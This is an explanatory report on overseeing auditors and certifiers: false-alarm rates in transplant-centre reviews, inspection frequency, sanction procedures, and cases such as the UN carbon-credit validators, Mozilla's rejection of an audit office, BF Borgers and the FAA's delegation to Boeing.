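Even a centre that treated every patient well could fail by bad luck, and each new report gave it another chance to fail. If a test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a good centre that takes it nine times has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.95⁹), assuming the results are independent.

Consecutive Medicare reports shared four-fifths of their data, so their results were not independent. Massie and Segev (2013), in *Rates of False Flagging Due to Statistical Artifact in CMS Evaluations*, simulated nine consecutive reports for centres whose patients all faced the same risk. Medicare's rule flagged 10.2 per cent of the centres at least once, though none was worse than the others. When they gave 5 per cent of centres twice the normal risk of death, the rule flagged only 32 per cent of those centres, and most of the centres it flagged had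 normal risk.

False flags were most common at large centres (16.2 per cent) and least common at small ones (2.5 per cent), probably because a small centre rarely has three more deaths than expected. But this also means that bad small centres are rarely flagged. If a small centre should expect one death but its patients face double the normal risk, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the five deaths needed for a flag.

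Two consecutive reports mostly cover the same deaths, so requiring a centre to be flagged in both is a weaker check than it seems. In January 2017, CMS stopped looking at earlier reports and began asking flagged centres for more recent data, as Schwartz explains in a blog post for the American Society of Transplantation. This is a better check because the recent data include patients who were not in the flagged report.

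Adding measures raises the number of false alarms, just as checking more often does. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system and reviews centres separately from Medicare, now uses different measures for the first 90 days after a transplant and the rest of the year. Malamon, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics*, found that linked measures and smaller groups of patients lead to more false alarms.

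An overseer can check an auditor often and still limit false alarms by updating a single probability that the auditor is unreliable, rather than starting a new test each time. A result the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance of a false alarm, however many checks the overseer makes. If the overseer starts at 10 per cent and has the error rates right, a good auditor has at most about a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching the 68 per cent limit for withdrawal. If the limit is 20 per cent, that chance could be as high as 44 per cent, which is tolerable for a review but not for ending someone's business.

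### The best rule, in theory

Akin and Heumann model a regulator who sees only a transplant centre's average survival rate. Some centres are naturally better than others, for example because they can hire good surgeons more easily. Any centre can raise its rate by investing in care, which helps patients, or by turning the sickest away, which harms them. The regulator announces how likely it is to flag a centre at each survival rate. Flags cost the centre money, and they also harm the public, because flagged centres perform fewer transplants.

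The best rule in this model never flags centres above a certain quality. To make the very best centres try harder, the regulator would have to flag the centres just below them more often, then the ones below those, and so on down to the worst. That would burden nearly every centre for a benefit that comes from only a few. Under the actual rule, about 40 per cent of centres likewise had no chance of a flag between 2007 and 2015.

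Even the best rule is too demanding for weak centres, which respond by turning patients away, and not demanding enough for strong ones, which invest less than they should. Studies that Akin and Heumann cite fit the prediction about weak centres. Low-performing centres became more selective under scrutiny, while high-performing ones did not change which patients they accepted.

Making reviews partly random can reduce the gaming. OPTN considered a plan with four tiers, in which the chance of a review would be zero for the best centres, 10 per cent for the next tier, 50 per cent for the third and 100 per cent for the worst. Turning away one patient would then usually change little, whereas under a single cut-off it might save a centre's approval. However, some good centres would be reviewed unnecessarily.

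These results assume that the regulator cannot detect when a centre turns patients away. OPTN now measures part of this directly by tracking how many offered organs a centre accepts and how many patients die before a transplant. Back-checks avoid the problem for auditors, because an auditor with a heavily polluting factory can still get a perfect score by reporting the pollution accurately.

A reform of the 56 organisations that recover organs from dead donors, each a regional monopoly, suggests that the best performers should not always be left alone. New rules in 2019 replaced self-reported figures with independently verified ones and ranked the organisations in three tiers. The top tier is recertified automatically, while the others face closer oversight or may lose their certification. The reform increased kidney recoveries by 29 per cent, according to NBER's *Consequences of Organ Procurement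 Reform*, and *Economic Incentives and Organ Procurement* finds the largest gains among organisations that were already doing best. One possible reason is that a ranking gives even good performers a position they could lose.

### How often to check

Checks must be frequent enough that an auditor who skips the work expects to lose more than they save. The minimum is

share of audits to check = extra cost of a proper audit / value of keeping the approval

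In Gujarat, taking real readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them. If every check exposed invented readings and the auditor then lost an approval worth 260,000 rupees in future income, checking one audit in ten would be enough to offset the savings from inventing them. If the approval were worth only 52,000 rupees, the overseer would have to check half of the audits.

In *Trust with Evidence*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Ahmadzadeh (2026) asks how checking should change over a long relationship. His example is a visa officer on a fixed salary who has to work to find out whether an applicant qualifies, and who prefers the same decision whatever the facts. The officer's employer can pay to check a file, lighten the officer's workload or fire the officer. An auditor who would rather pass every client is in a similar position to the officer.

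Under the employer's best policy, trust is the probability of not checking, and it grows each time a check confirms that the officer did the work and decided correctly. When trust is low, the employer checks both kinds of decision, but more often the kind the officer prefers. Once the officer has enough to lose, the employer checks only the preferred kind. If an auditor prefers to pass, an overseer following this policy would eventually stop checking the auditor's rejections but keep checking the passes.

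In the model, the employer can reduce checks as the officer gets closer to a reward, because the officer then has more to lose by being fired. The employer is not responding to new evidence of honesty, since an officer who keeps the job has complied all along. The reward is permission to skip some of the work, which few overseers could offer a boiler inspector. Ahmadzadeh finds that if the employer can pay flexible bonuses instead, it no longer needs to lighten the workload or change the rate of checking over time. An overseer that can pay for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, therefore has less reason to relax its checks.

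A strong preference for one decision changes the result. The employer then checks only decisions of that kind, and loses trust in the officer each time one goes unchecked. After enough of these in a row, it fires an officer who has done nothing wrong. Overseers of auditors could avoid this by checking some of an auditor's passes before acting on a suspicious run of them.

The model leaves out changes in skill. If a monitor's skill can decay during quiet years, as Marinovic and Szydlowski assume, a good record from five years ago is weak evidence of its skill today, and checks should never fall to zero.

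The timing of inspections matters as well as their frequency. Ahmadzadeh cites Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle, who found that predictable inspections are best for innovation, where effort brings breakthroughs, and random ones are usually best for maintenance, where effort prevents breakdowns. Auditing is closer to maintenance. An auditor who knows the date of the next inspection can neglect the work until shortly before it.

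### Fixed limits or judgement?

If a fixed limit is published, everyone knows in advance what will happen when it is breached, and the official who applies it has less room to do a favour for a powerful firm. Before 2007, CMS had no explicit criteria for removing a transplant centre, so failing the government's minimum standards had no certain consequence. *Payer leverage and hospital compliance with a benchmark* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that about a fifth of federally funded heart, liver and lung programmes were failing those standards.

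People can still lobby to change the limit itself, though. American transplant limits have tended to loosen. After CMS relaxed and then dropped its own requirement, OPTN raised the risk at which it flags adult transplant programmes from 1.75 times the expected level to 2.25 times. In its proposal, OPTN said it aimed to flag fewer programmes and so remove a barrier to transplants. The change may well have been right for patients, but it shows that a limit holds only while the body that sets it is willing to keep it.

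A limit based on rank triggers the same number of reviews however good or bad performance is overall. OPTN's first rule, in 1987, flagged programmes whose survival rates were in the bottom 5 per cent (OPTN, 2021). Such a rule flags about one programme in 20, even if all of them are excellent or half are dangerous. An absolute standard avoids this problem, as does a comparison with a fixed past year.

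OPTN now flags an adult programme if it is more than 50 per cent likely that the programme's risk of graft failure exceeds 2.25 times the expected level. This takes sample size into account, since a few bad results at a small programme do not make such a high risk probable. By the decision rule above, a 50 per cent limit treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. That limit seems too high for a flag that leads only to an inquiry and monitoring, though it is easier to defend if flags frighten programmes into doing fewer transplants. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy*, a statistical study of kidney centres, gives 95 per cent as an example of a limit, which would make sense if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss.

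Judgement can take account of facts that a formula omits. CMS let transplant centres that failed the limit plead mitigating factors. Its *Process For Requesting Consideration of Mitigating Factors* included among these whether patients had other approved centres nearby. This is humane, but it makes the only provider in a region hard to remove. If withdrawal in the earlier example caused a further 100 of disruption, whether the auditor was good or bad, the limit for withdrawing approval without a review would rise from 20 to 40 per cent. An overseer can lower the limit again by arranging a replacement in advance.

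Fixed limits work best for deciding when to open a review, because mistakes at that stage do little harm and the main danger is that an official won't act for fear of giving offence. Withdrawing approval needs judgement, because small samples and unusual clients can make a good auditor look bad. It would be harder for officials to pass off a favour as judgement if they published their reasons whenever a flagged auditor kept its approval.

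### Is one grave failure enough?

Suppose an inspector passes a faulty boiler, which explodes and kills ten people. At the error rates given earlier, a bad inspector is four times as likely as a good one to miss a given fault, so this miss alone raises the probability that the inspector is bad from 10 to 31 per cent. If the inspector also found nine other faults and missed no others, the probability is about 1 per cent. How easy the fault was to find matters much more than the number of deaths. The deaths change neither figure, because inspectors, good or bad, have little control over which of their misses turn deadly.

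One proven forgery can be enough to justify re-examining an auditor. Suppose that 10 per cent of auditors are bad, and that one in five bad auditors invents readings, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. A single proven case then raises the probability that an auditor is bad from 10 to 96 per cent. It also casts doubt on the auditor's other reports, which an honest mistake usually does not.

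Greater possible harm also lowers the limit for withdrawing approval without a review. If the harm from keeping a bad auditor were 9,900 instead of 400, the limit would fall to 1 per cent. Since one auditor in ten is bad to begin with, the overseer would then have to remove every auditor before testing any. When the stakes are that high, it makes more sense to test all auditors often and suspend a suspect's work during a quick review. CMS also treated urgent danger differently from a poor record. Under a later version of its procedure, *Process for Requesting Consideration of Mitigating Factors*, a transplant centre could not plead mitigating factors if its patients were in immediate jeopardy.

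## How is approval withdrawn, and what happens to earlier certificates?

Once an overseer concludes that an auditor is unreliable, it can choose among several sanctions. From mildest to harshest, the usual ones are:

1. Notice. The overseer tells the auditor in writing what is wrong.
2. Corrective plan. The auditor explains the cause of the fault and promises to fix it by a deadline.
3. Closer monitoring. The overseer visits more often, watches more audits or reads more files.
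4. Reduced scope. The auditor loses approval for some kinds of audit, or in some places, and keeps the rest.
5. Suspension. The auditor stops some or all of its approved work until it has corrected the faults.
6. Withdrawal. The approval ends, and the auditor has to apply again from the beginning.
7. Ban. The firm or a named person may not practise, for some years or for good.

Accreditation bodies normally escalate sanctions step by step, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for Harmonization of Sanctions* (2010). The process can start with an unresolved fault, a justified complaint, misuse of the accreditation symbol or unpaid fees. This gradual approach corrects honest mistakes with little disruption, but it also lets a dishonest auditor keep working. If the first three steps take four months each, the auditor can sign reports for another year before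 anyone restricts its work.

Fraud is treated differently. Under the 2010 document, an accreditation body that has proven evidence of fraud must start the withdrawal process. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires the same but leaves out the word "proven". The omission is sensible because the process is supposed to establish whether the evidence is good enough.

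### Who decides, and after what hearing?

Under ISO/IEC 17011, a case that ends in a sanction runs as follows:

1. The assessors report each fault in writing, and the auditor can question the findings at a closing meeting.
2. The accreditation body sets a deadline. The auditor has to analyse how far the fault extends and what caused it, and say what it will do.
3. The accreditation body reviews the response, and may ask for evidence or visit again.
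4. If the fault remains, people who took no part in the assessment decide on the sanction.
5. The auditor receives the decision in writing and can appeal. Somebody with no part in the matter must make or approve the decision on the appeal.
6. After a suspension, the accreditation body applies written criteria to decide whether to lift it.

Separating assessors from decision-makers protects an auditor from an assessor with a grudge. But both groups act for the same accreditation body, which is also responsible for the appeal. The standard's clauses on sanctions and appeals require no oral hearing, set no deadline for an appeal and don't specify whether the sanction applies while an appeal is pending.

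The United Nations set clearer rules on these points for the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme that issued carbon credits for projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Private firms called validators checked the projects. The UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2005) required the scheme's Executive Board to offer a validator a hearing before recommending its suspension. The suspension took effect as soon as the Board recommended it, but remained provisional until a conference of governments made the final decision. If a suspension would harm registered projects, their owners were also entitled to a hearing.

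Sometimes even a hearing takes too long. In the earlier example, a review costs 5, and a bad auditor does 40 units of harm before it ends. Suppose the overseer can also suspend the auditor during the review. This prevents the 40 if the auditor is bad and costs 20 if the auditor is good. If *P* is the probability that the auditor is bad, suspending first is better when

40*P* > 20(1 − *P*)

or when *P* is more than a third. An auditor who missed three of ten seeded faults, and so had a 29 per cent chance of being bad, would keep working during the review. One who missed four, and had a 71 per cent chance, would not.

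Temporary suspension also makes it harder to justify withdrawing approval without a review. In the earlier example, the overseer should withdraw approval immediately once *P* passes 68 per cent. If it can suspend the auditor while it investigates, that threshold rises to about 94 per cent, because a suspension gives the public the same protection and the overseer can reverse it.

### Certificates already issued

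Removing an auditor leaves the question of what to do about its earlier certificates. An overseer has four main choices:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them valid | The fault is recent, or unlikely to have affected results | Unsafe products stay on sale |
| Set an end date | Clients need time to find another auditor | Unsafe products stay on sale until then |
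| Re-check a sample | Nobody knows how many certificates are unsound | A sample can miss a rare but deadly fault |
| Void them all | The auditor invented its results, or one failure could kill | Clients with sound products lose their approval |

Suppose a removed auditor has issued 1,000 certificates. If the overseer re-checks 59 at random and finds them all sound, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the total are unsound. If 12 of the 59 are unsound, there are probably about 200 unsound certificates in total, and the overseer should re-check the rest, starting with those for products that could do the most harm. Where a single faulty product could kill, it should re-check every certificate for that kind of product, whatever the sample shows.

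A forged test report is no evidence that a product is safe, but the product may still be safe, so voiding its certificate is hard on a manufacturer who knew nothing of the forgery. But if certificates always stayed valid after an auditor lost its approval, a manufacturer would risk nothing by choosing the most lenient auditor.

### Article 46

The EU's rules for medical devices combine several of these choices. A notified body must certify most riskier devices before their makers can sell them, and a national authority designates and supervises each notified body. Article 46 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires the authority to suspend, restrict or wholly or partly withdraw a designation if the notified body no longer meets the requirements, neglects its duties or fails to correct faults. The authority chooses the sanction based on how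 serious the failure is. It can suspend a designation for up to a year and renew the suspension once. The article does not provide for a hearing or appeal, so those depend on national law.

The main deadlines are:

| Deadline | Who has to act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | National authority | Inform the European Commission and the other member states |
| 10 days | Notified body | Inform the manufacturers concerned |
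| 3 months after notifying the change | National authority | Report on how it affects existing certificates |
| 9 months after withdrawal | Manufacturer | Obtain a new certificate or an extension |
| 12 months after withdrawal | Replacement notified body | Finish assessing the devices |

The authority must make the notified body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should never have issued, within a reasonable period that the authority sets. Other certificates remain valid during a suspension if the authority does one of two things. It can confirm within a month that the certificates raise no safety issue and set out a timetable for fixing the faults. Or it can confirm that the notified body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and say whether the body can still monitor existing ones. If the body cannot, each manufacturer has three months to show that another notified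 body has temporarily taken over.

After a notified body's designation is withdrawn, its certificates stay valid for nine months, but only if the health authority in the manufacturer's country confirms that the devices raise no safety issue and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for them. The health authority can then extend the certificates by three months at a time, for up to a year, so they can remain valid for up to 21 months after the withdrawal. Some extensions are almost inevitable, because the new body has 12 months to finish its assessment and the certificates initially last only nine.

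These are the terms adopted in 2017. The European Union has amended the regulation since, and the current consolidated text dates from July 2026.

### The UN suspends its validators

Between November 2008 and March 2010, the CDM's Executive Board suspended four validators, including the three largest. The first was DNV, a Norwegian firm that validated about half of the projects seeking registration, according to International Rivers' *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*. The Board had sent assessors to DNV's Oslo office for a spot check, where they examined a sample of five projects. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* records that they found no evidence that the named technical experts had contributed to the work, and that in one case an unqualified person had approved it. DNV replied that its procedures did not require some of the missing documents.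 After hearing DNV, the Board rejected much of its defence and suspended it for 11 weeks.

The case against SGS, a British validator, began when the CDM Executive Board noticed that SGS's latest request for one project contradicted documents it had submitted earlier, according to the Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of non-conformities and identified corrective actions*. A spot check found that SGS's internal reviewers were missing mistakes in draft reports. The Board suspended SGS in September 2009, eight weeks after the spot check began, and let it return 12 weeks later. The Board did not think the contradiction had affected the number of credits already issued.

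The evidence against the German validator TÜV SÜD was more serious because it had approved some projects despite doubting that they needed carbon credits to go ahead, a basic condition of the scheme. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* allowed it to continue work under existing contracts but not to submit new requests for registration or credits. It had six months to correct its faults or lose its accreditation. TÜV SÜD had already appealed, but the appeal panel found its objections unsubstantiated. The Board complained that the panel had exceeded its powers by reviewing the case and making its own recommendations.

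Registered projects kept their status unless the suspended validator's report on them had significant deficiencies. If a second validator then found that the UN had issued too many credits, the suspended validator had 30 days to buy and cancel an equal number, and had to pay for the review. This rule compensated for the excess credits without penalizing the project, but it applied only to validators that had been suspended.

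The suspensions brought no clear improvement. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)* (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), a report for the conservation group WWF, compared how the Board treated projects that validators had approved. The share the Board registered without corrections fell from 41 per cent in the 2009 rating to 36 per cent in 2010, while rejections rose from 6 to 7 per cent. SGS's score improved but DNV's got worse. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the suspensions, because the 2010 figures include projects from before them and the Board may have become stricter.

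Schneider and Mohr found similar problems at all the large validators, which suggests a common cause. One possible cause is that project developers chose and paid the validators. The scheme's accreditation panel considered having the Board hire them instead, but it feared disputes over who got which project and recommended no change.

### Mozilla and Ernst & Young Hong Kong

When a web browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate to confirm the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, auditors examine the authorities, and browser makers decide which authorities and auditors to trust. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated a Chinese authority called WoSign and a related one, StartCom. Both companies had backdated certificates to hide the use of SHA-1, an outdated security method no longer allowed in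 new certificates.

Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office audited WoSign. Mozilla could find fault with the audit without repeating it, because many of WoSign's violations were visible in its certificates and published policies. Mozilla's public file of the evidence, *CA/WoSign Issues*, describes certificates that contained an unverified advertisement. Google had told Mozilla that a competent auditor should have caught many of the problems.

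Google sent Mozilla its report in August 2016. By late September Mozilla had publicly criticised the auditor, Ernst & Young Hong Kong, as The Register (2016) reported. In October Mozilla (2016) announced that it would no longer accept that office's audits. The decision did not affect the firm's other offices or its right to audit company accounts. Mozilla took public comments before it acted. It told WoSign how to reapply, but it set no date or conditions for the auditor's return.

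WoSign and StartCom were certifiers themselves, so Mozilla also had to decide what to do about their certificates. Firefox would reject any issued after 21 October 2016 but continue to accept older ones, as the PKI Consortium (2016) explains. Mozilla also blocked the backdated SHA-1 certificates it had identified. A company that falsifies dates can easily evade a cut-off date, so Mozilla warned that it might remove both authorities sooner if they backdated again, according to SecurityWeek. Mozilla later scheduled their removal for January 2018, which gave website owners about 15 months to replace their certificates.

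### The end of BF Borgers

BF Borgers, the American firm that passed off old working papers as new, had the eighth-largest number of public-company clients in the country, according to Fortune (2024). Its faults were known, because PCAOB inspectors had examined ten of its audits in 2021 and published a report in December 2022 (PCAOB, 2022). Beyoud, Weinstein and White (2024) reported that the firm's deficiency rate was 100 per cent in both 2021 and 2022.

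That rate alone did not set BF Borgers far apart from other firms. Withum Smith+Brown, another busy firm, had a rate of 80 per cent in 2022, and BDO had 66 per cent. A clearer warning was that BF Borgers had more than doubled its clients between 2019 and 2021 without adding staff, and that one person was responsible for 147 audits, more than anyone can properly supervise. The PCAOB could have treated this as grounds for an urgent review without first proving fraud.

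The SEC barred the firm and its owner on 3 May 2024, over 16 months after the PCAOB's report. The ban took effect at once because both had agreed to it. They also agreed to pay a combined $14 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC did not void the firm's earlier audits, but companies could not use them again. Under the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), a new auditor had to audit every year shown in a new annual report. Annual reports usually cover at least two years, so the new auditor usually had to audit the current year and re-audit at least one earlier year. Companies did not automatically have to amend old reports, but they had to consider whether those reports contained errors.

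Clients' quarterly reports were due within days of the ban. CFO Brew (2024) reported that on 20 May the SEC gave them 30 extra days instead of the usual five, partly because few auditors were available to take over. Bloomberg Law later found that about 70 of the firm's roughly 180 clients had still not announced a new auditor. Some of the smaller ones were struggling with the cost. A company without audited accounts has trouble raising money and can be removed from a stock exchange.

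| | UN validators | Ernst & Young Hong Kong | BF Borgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A UN board, subject to governments | Mozilla | The SEC, by settlement |
| Main evidence | Spot checks of files and staff qualifications | Violations visible in public certificates | Copied working papers and missing reviews |
| Speed | Eight weeks from spot check to suspension (SGS) | About two months from Google's report | Over 16 months from the PCAOB's report |
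| Earlier work | Projects usually stayed registered | WoSign's older certificates were phased out | Old reports stood, but new ones needed new audits |
| Aftermath | DNV and SGS returned within 12 weeks | No date set for the auditor's return | Many clients struggled to find an auditor |

Mozilla could act quickly because the evidence was public and it needed nobody's permission to stop relying on an auditor. The UN Board was also quick, since it only had to show that validators had broken its rules. The SEC took longer because it had to support an accusation of fraud, although the PCAOB's inspectors had the evidence for a milder sanction much earlier.

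### Auditors too important to remove

When an overseer removes an auditor, rivals have to take on its clients. Suppose the auditor has a share *s* of the market. To absorb all its clients at once, the rivals have to increase their work by at least

*s* / (1 − *s*)

| Share of the removed auditor | Extra work for its rivals |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

DNV's rivals would have had to double their work to replace it. The Joint Commission covers about 83 per cent of accredited American hospitals, so its rivals would need to do almost six times as much work as they do now to replace it.

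A large auditor knows that removing it would cause chaos, so it may not believe a regulator's threat to withdraw its approval. In the Gujarat example, an auditor saved 26,000 rupees by inventing readings and stood to lose an approval worth 260,000. Checking one audit in ten was enough to deter it. But if the auditor thinks there is only a one in five chance that the regulator would carry out the threat, the regulator has to check half of its audits. If the auditor puts the chance below one in ten, even checking every audit is not enough.

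The collapse of Arthur Andersen left four very large accounting firms. A multinational company that wants to change auditors has even fewer to choose from, because one of the four is already its auditor and others may sell it services that its auditor is not allowed to provide. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, but prosecutors deferred the charges instead of taking the firm to trial. KPMG's cooperation was one reason for leniency, but prosecutors had also just seen an indictment destroy Andersen, and a second collapse would have left only three very large firms.

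George Kramer suspects that PCAOB inspections of the largest audit firms have become lax. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he quotes a major law firm's advice that there has never been a better time to challenge the board's findings. He does not show that the small number of large audit firms explains any leniency, but their small number strengthens their position in a dispute.

In Europe, a shortage of notified bodies weakens Article 46, under which certificates for medical devices remain valid after a withdrawal only if another notified body takes responsibility for them. The European Union (2024) acknowledged that notified bodies still lacked the capacity to certify the many diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, that needed certificates. If the other bodies have no spare capacity, safe devices could disappear from hospitals, so a national authority has a strong reason not to withdraw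 the designation of a large notified body.

### Making removal believable

The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009) proposed a reserve system in which the Board would directly hire another validator to finish a suspended firm's work. It also suggested requiring insurance against suspension. Insurance would compensate clients for delays, but only the reserve would provide someone to finish the work, and it would need funding even in years without suspensions.

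The panel also argued that the Board had by then accredited enough validators for the market to cope with losing one or two. But the number of accredited validators is a poor measure of capacity. Of the 19 validators whose projects Schneider and Mohr counted over two years, only five had completed at least 40 cases. Accrediting more validators also increases competition, which can make auditors more lenient when clients choose their auditors.

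Moving clients in stages requires less spare capacity at other auditors. Suppose a removed auditor has a quarter of the market and its rivals can take on another 5 per cent of the market every three months. The move takes 15 months, which fits within Article 46's limit of 21 months but not within the 30 days the SEC gave BF Borgers' clients. The riskiest clients should move first, because the old auditor's certificates are the only protection for those still waiting. Moving in stages works better when the auditor was incompetent than when it committed fraud, because waiting is more dangerous after fraud.

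Partial withdrawal limits the disruption further. Mozilla rejected a single office's audits, and the UN Board suspended KEMCO, a South Korean validator, for only 12 kinds of project. But if an audit firm's managers reward leniency everywhere, removing one office leaves the others with the same incentives.

A ban on new clients is a more credible threat than full withdrawal, because existing clients keep their auditor while the firm loses future income. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new public-company clients for six months because of its business dealings with a client, the software company PeopleSoft. Ernst & Young was by then one of only four very large audit firms, so this sanction can be used even against the largest. Existing clients remain exposed to poor audits, though, so the overseer should re-check some of the firm's audits of those clients during the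 ban.

Overseers can also punish individuals. *Ex-BF Borgers Partner's Bad Auditing Judgment Results in $15,000 Fine* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the PCAOB fined a former BF Borgers partner $15,000 for failures in two consecutive audits of the software company NetSol Technologies. If a partner expects a one in ten chance of such a fine, it costs only $1,500 on average, which is little compared with the income from a valuable client. Barring a partner from auditing is a much stronger deterrent, and it is practical because a large firm can give the client another partner. But if the firm's pay still depends on keeping clients happy, the new partner will be under the same pressure to approve.

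## What happened when aviation and medical device checks failed?

Mozilla withdrew its trust from only one office of an audit firm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also withdrew approval only in part when it took one power away from the aircraft maker Boeing in 2019. It restored that power in full in July 2026.

### How the FAA delegates its work

An airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the factory can repeatedly build to that design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA is responsible for all three, but it has only about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*.

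The FAA therefore authorises some of Boeing's own employees to act for it, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization that began in 2009. It works like this:

1. The FAA sets the safety standards and decides which tasks to delegate.
2. Boeing's ordinary engineers and factory staff supply test results and other data.
3. Boeing's delegates, who work in a separate unit, judge whether the design or aircraft complies and sign for the FAA.
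4. The FAA audits the unit and can take any task back.

Boeing pays the delegates and must keep the rest of the company from pressuring them. The delegates know the aircraft better than a visiting inspector could, but a strict decision may delay a delivery that Boeing is counting on.

### What the delegates knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions and relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

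Some of Boeing's delegates had known of the danger, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activations and faulty sensor data, the same problems that later brought down both aircraft. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA.

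Some of this silence was within the FAA's rules. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

DOT OIG, the inspector general's office that audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 Max. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. By 2016 it had delegated 87 per cent of the certification work, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. With so much delegated, the FAA depended on its delegates to tell it which risks needed attention.

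The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Because the FAA's staff faced pressure too, the agency would not have solved everything by doing more of the work itself.

### Taking back one power

On 26 November 2019 the FAA announced that only its own employees would issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It would keep the task until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes". In February 2022 it did the same for the 787, another Boeing airliner, because of production faults. Boeing's delegates kept their other tasks.

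This remedy did not address the failure that caused the crashes. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, and MCAS was part of that design, so FAA inspectors would have had no more reason than Boeing's delegates to reject the two aircraft over it. Congress dealt with design in a separate law in 2020. According to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), the law stops the FAA from delegating certain work on safety-critical features until the FAA has checked the maker's assumptions about how people will react.

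In August 2023, after more than 900 final inspections, FAA officials asked their superiors to give the power back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request had seen "a steady improvement" in Boeing's aircraft. But DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, a total increase of nearly three per inspection. The FAA had inspected only three 787s, too few to show any trend.

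Inspectors may have found more problems because they had become stricter, but even then the figures would not have been evidence of improvement. The managers behind the request also did not know that the FAA was still investigating complaints of pressure on Boeing's delegates. When DOT OIG asked for the criteria for returning the power, the FAA said they existed but could not produce them.

### The door plug

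On 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills the space for an exit the airline does not need. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened this one to repair some rivets, then closed it without the bolts that hold it in place.

Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months before the accident, when FAA employees were issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX. Taking the authority to issue these certificates away from Boeing had therefore not prevented the accident. An inspector cannot easily see bolts behind the cabin lining of a finished aircraft, so the mistake needed to be caught during assembly.

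Investigators blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to make sure that workers followed its process for removing parts. They also found that the FAA's poor surveillance and audit planning had contributed, because the FAA had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with that process, CBS News reported.

The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though its policy required only 54. DOT OIG explains why so many audits achieved so little:

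- Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors chose what to audit partly by their own experience, and had no full record of what they had already covered.
- They rarely came outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could not see some tasks at all.
- They recorded 107 faults in inspection and testing at the 737 factory but called only three of them systemic. One "isolated" fault was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft.

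The label mattered because when inspectors called a fault isolated, Boeing could correct it without looking for the cause.

The FAA also overlooked a simple warning about the 787 in manufacturing inspection records that it did not require its inspectors to read. When a factory starts making a part, the manufacturer is supposed to measure an early example against the design and repeat this until everything conforms. One supplier first did this on the 534th fuselage section it built. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection of this kind, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. Faulty parts for the 787 led to more than $5.8 billion in losses from rework.

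### How Boeing earned the power back

DOT OIG recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning the power to Boeing, and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. Meanwhile it kept Boeing's wider authorisation on a short lease, renewing it in 2022 and again in 2025 for three years instead of the standard five. The power to issue airworthiness certificates came back in two steps:

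| Starting date | Who issued certificates for the 737 MAX | Who issued certificates for the 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2019 | Boeing's delegates | Boeing's delegates |
| 26 November 2019 | FAA | Boeing's delegates |
| 15 February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks |
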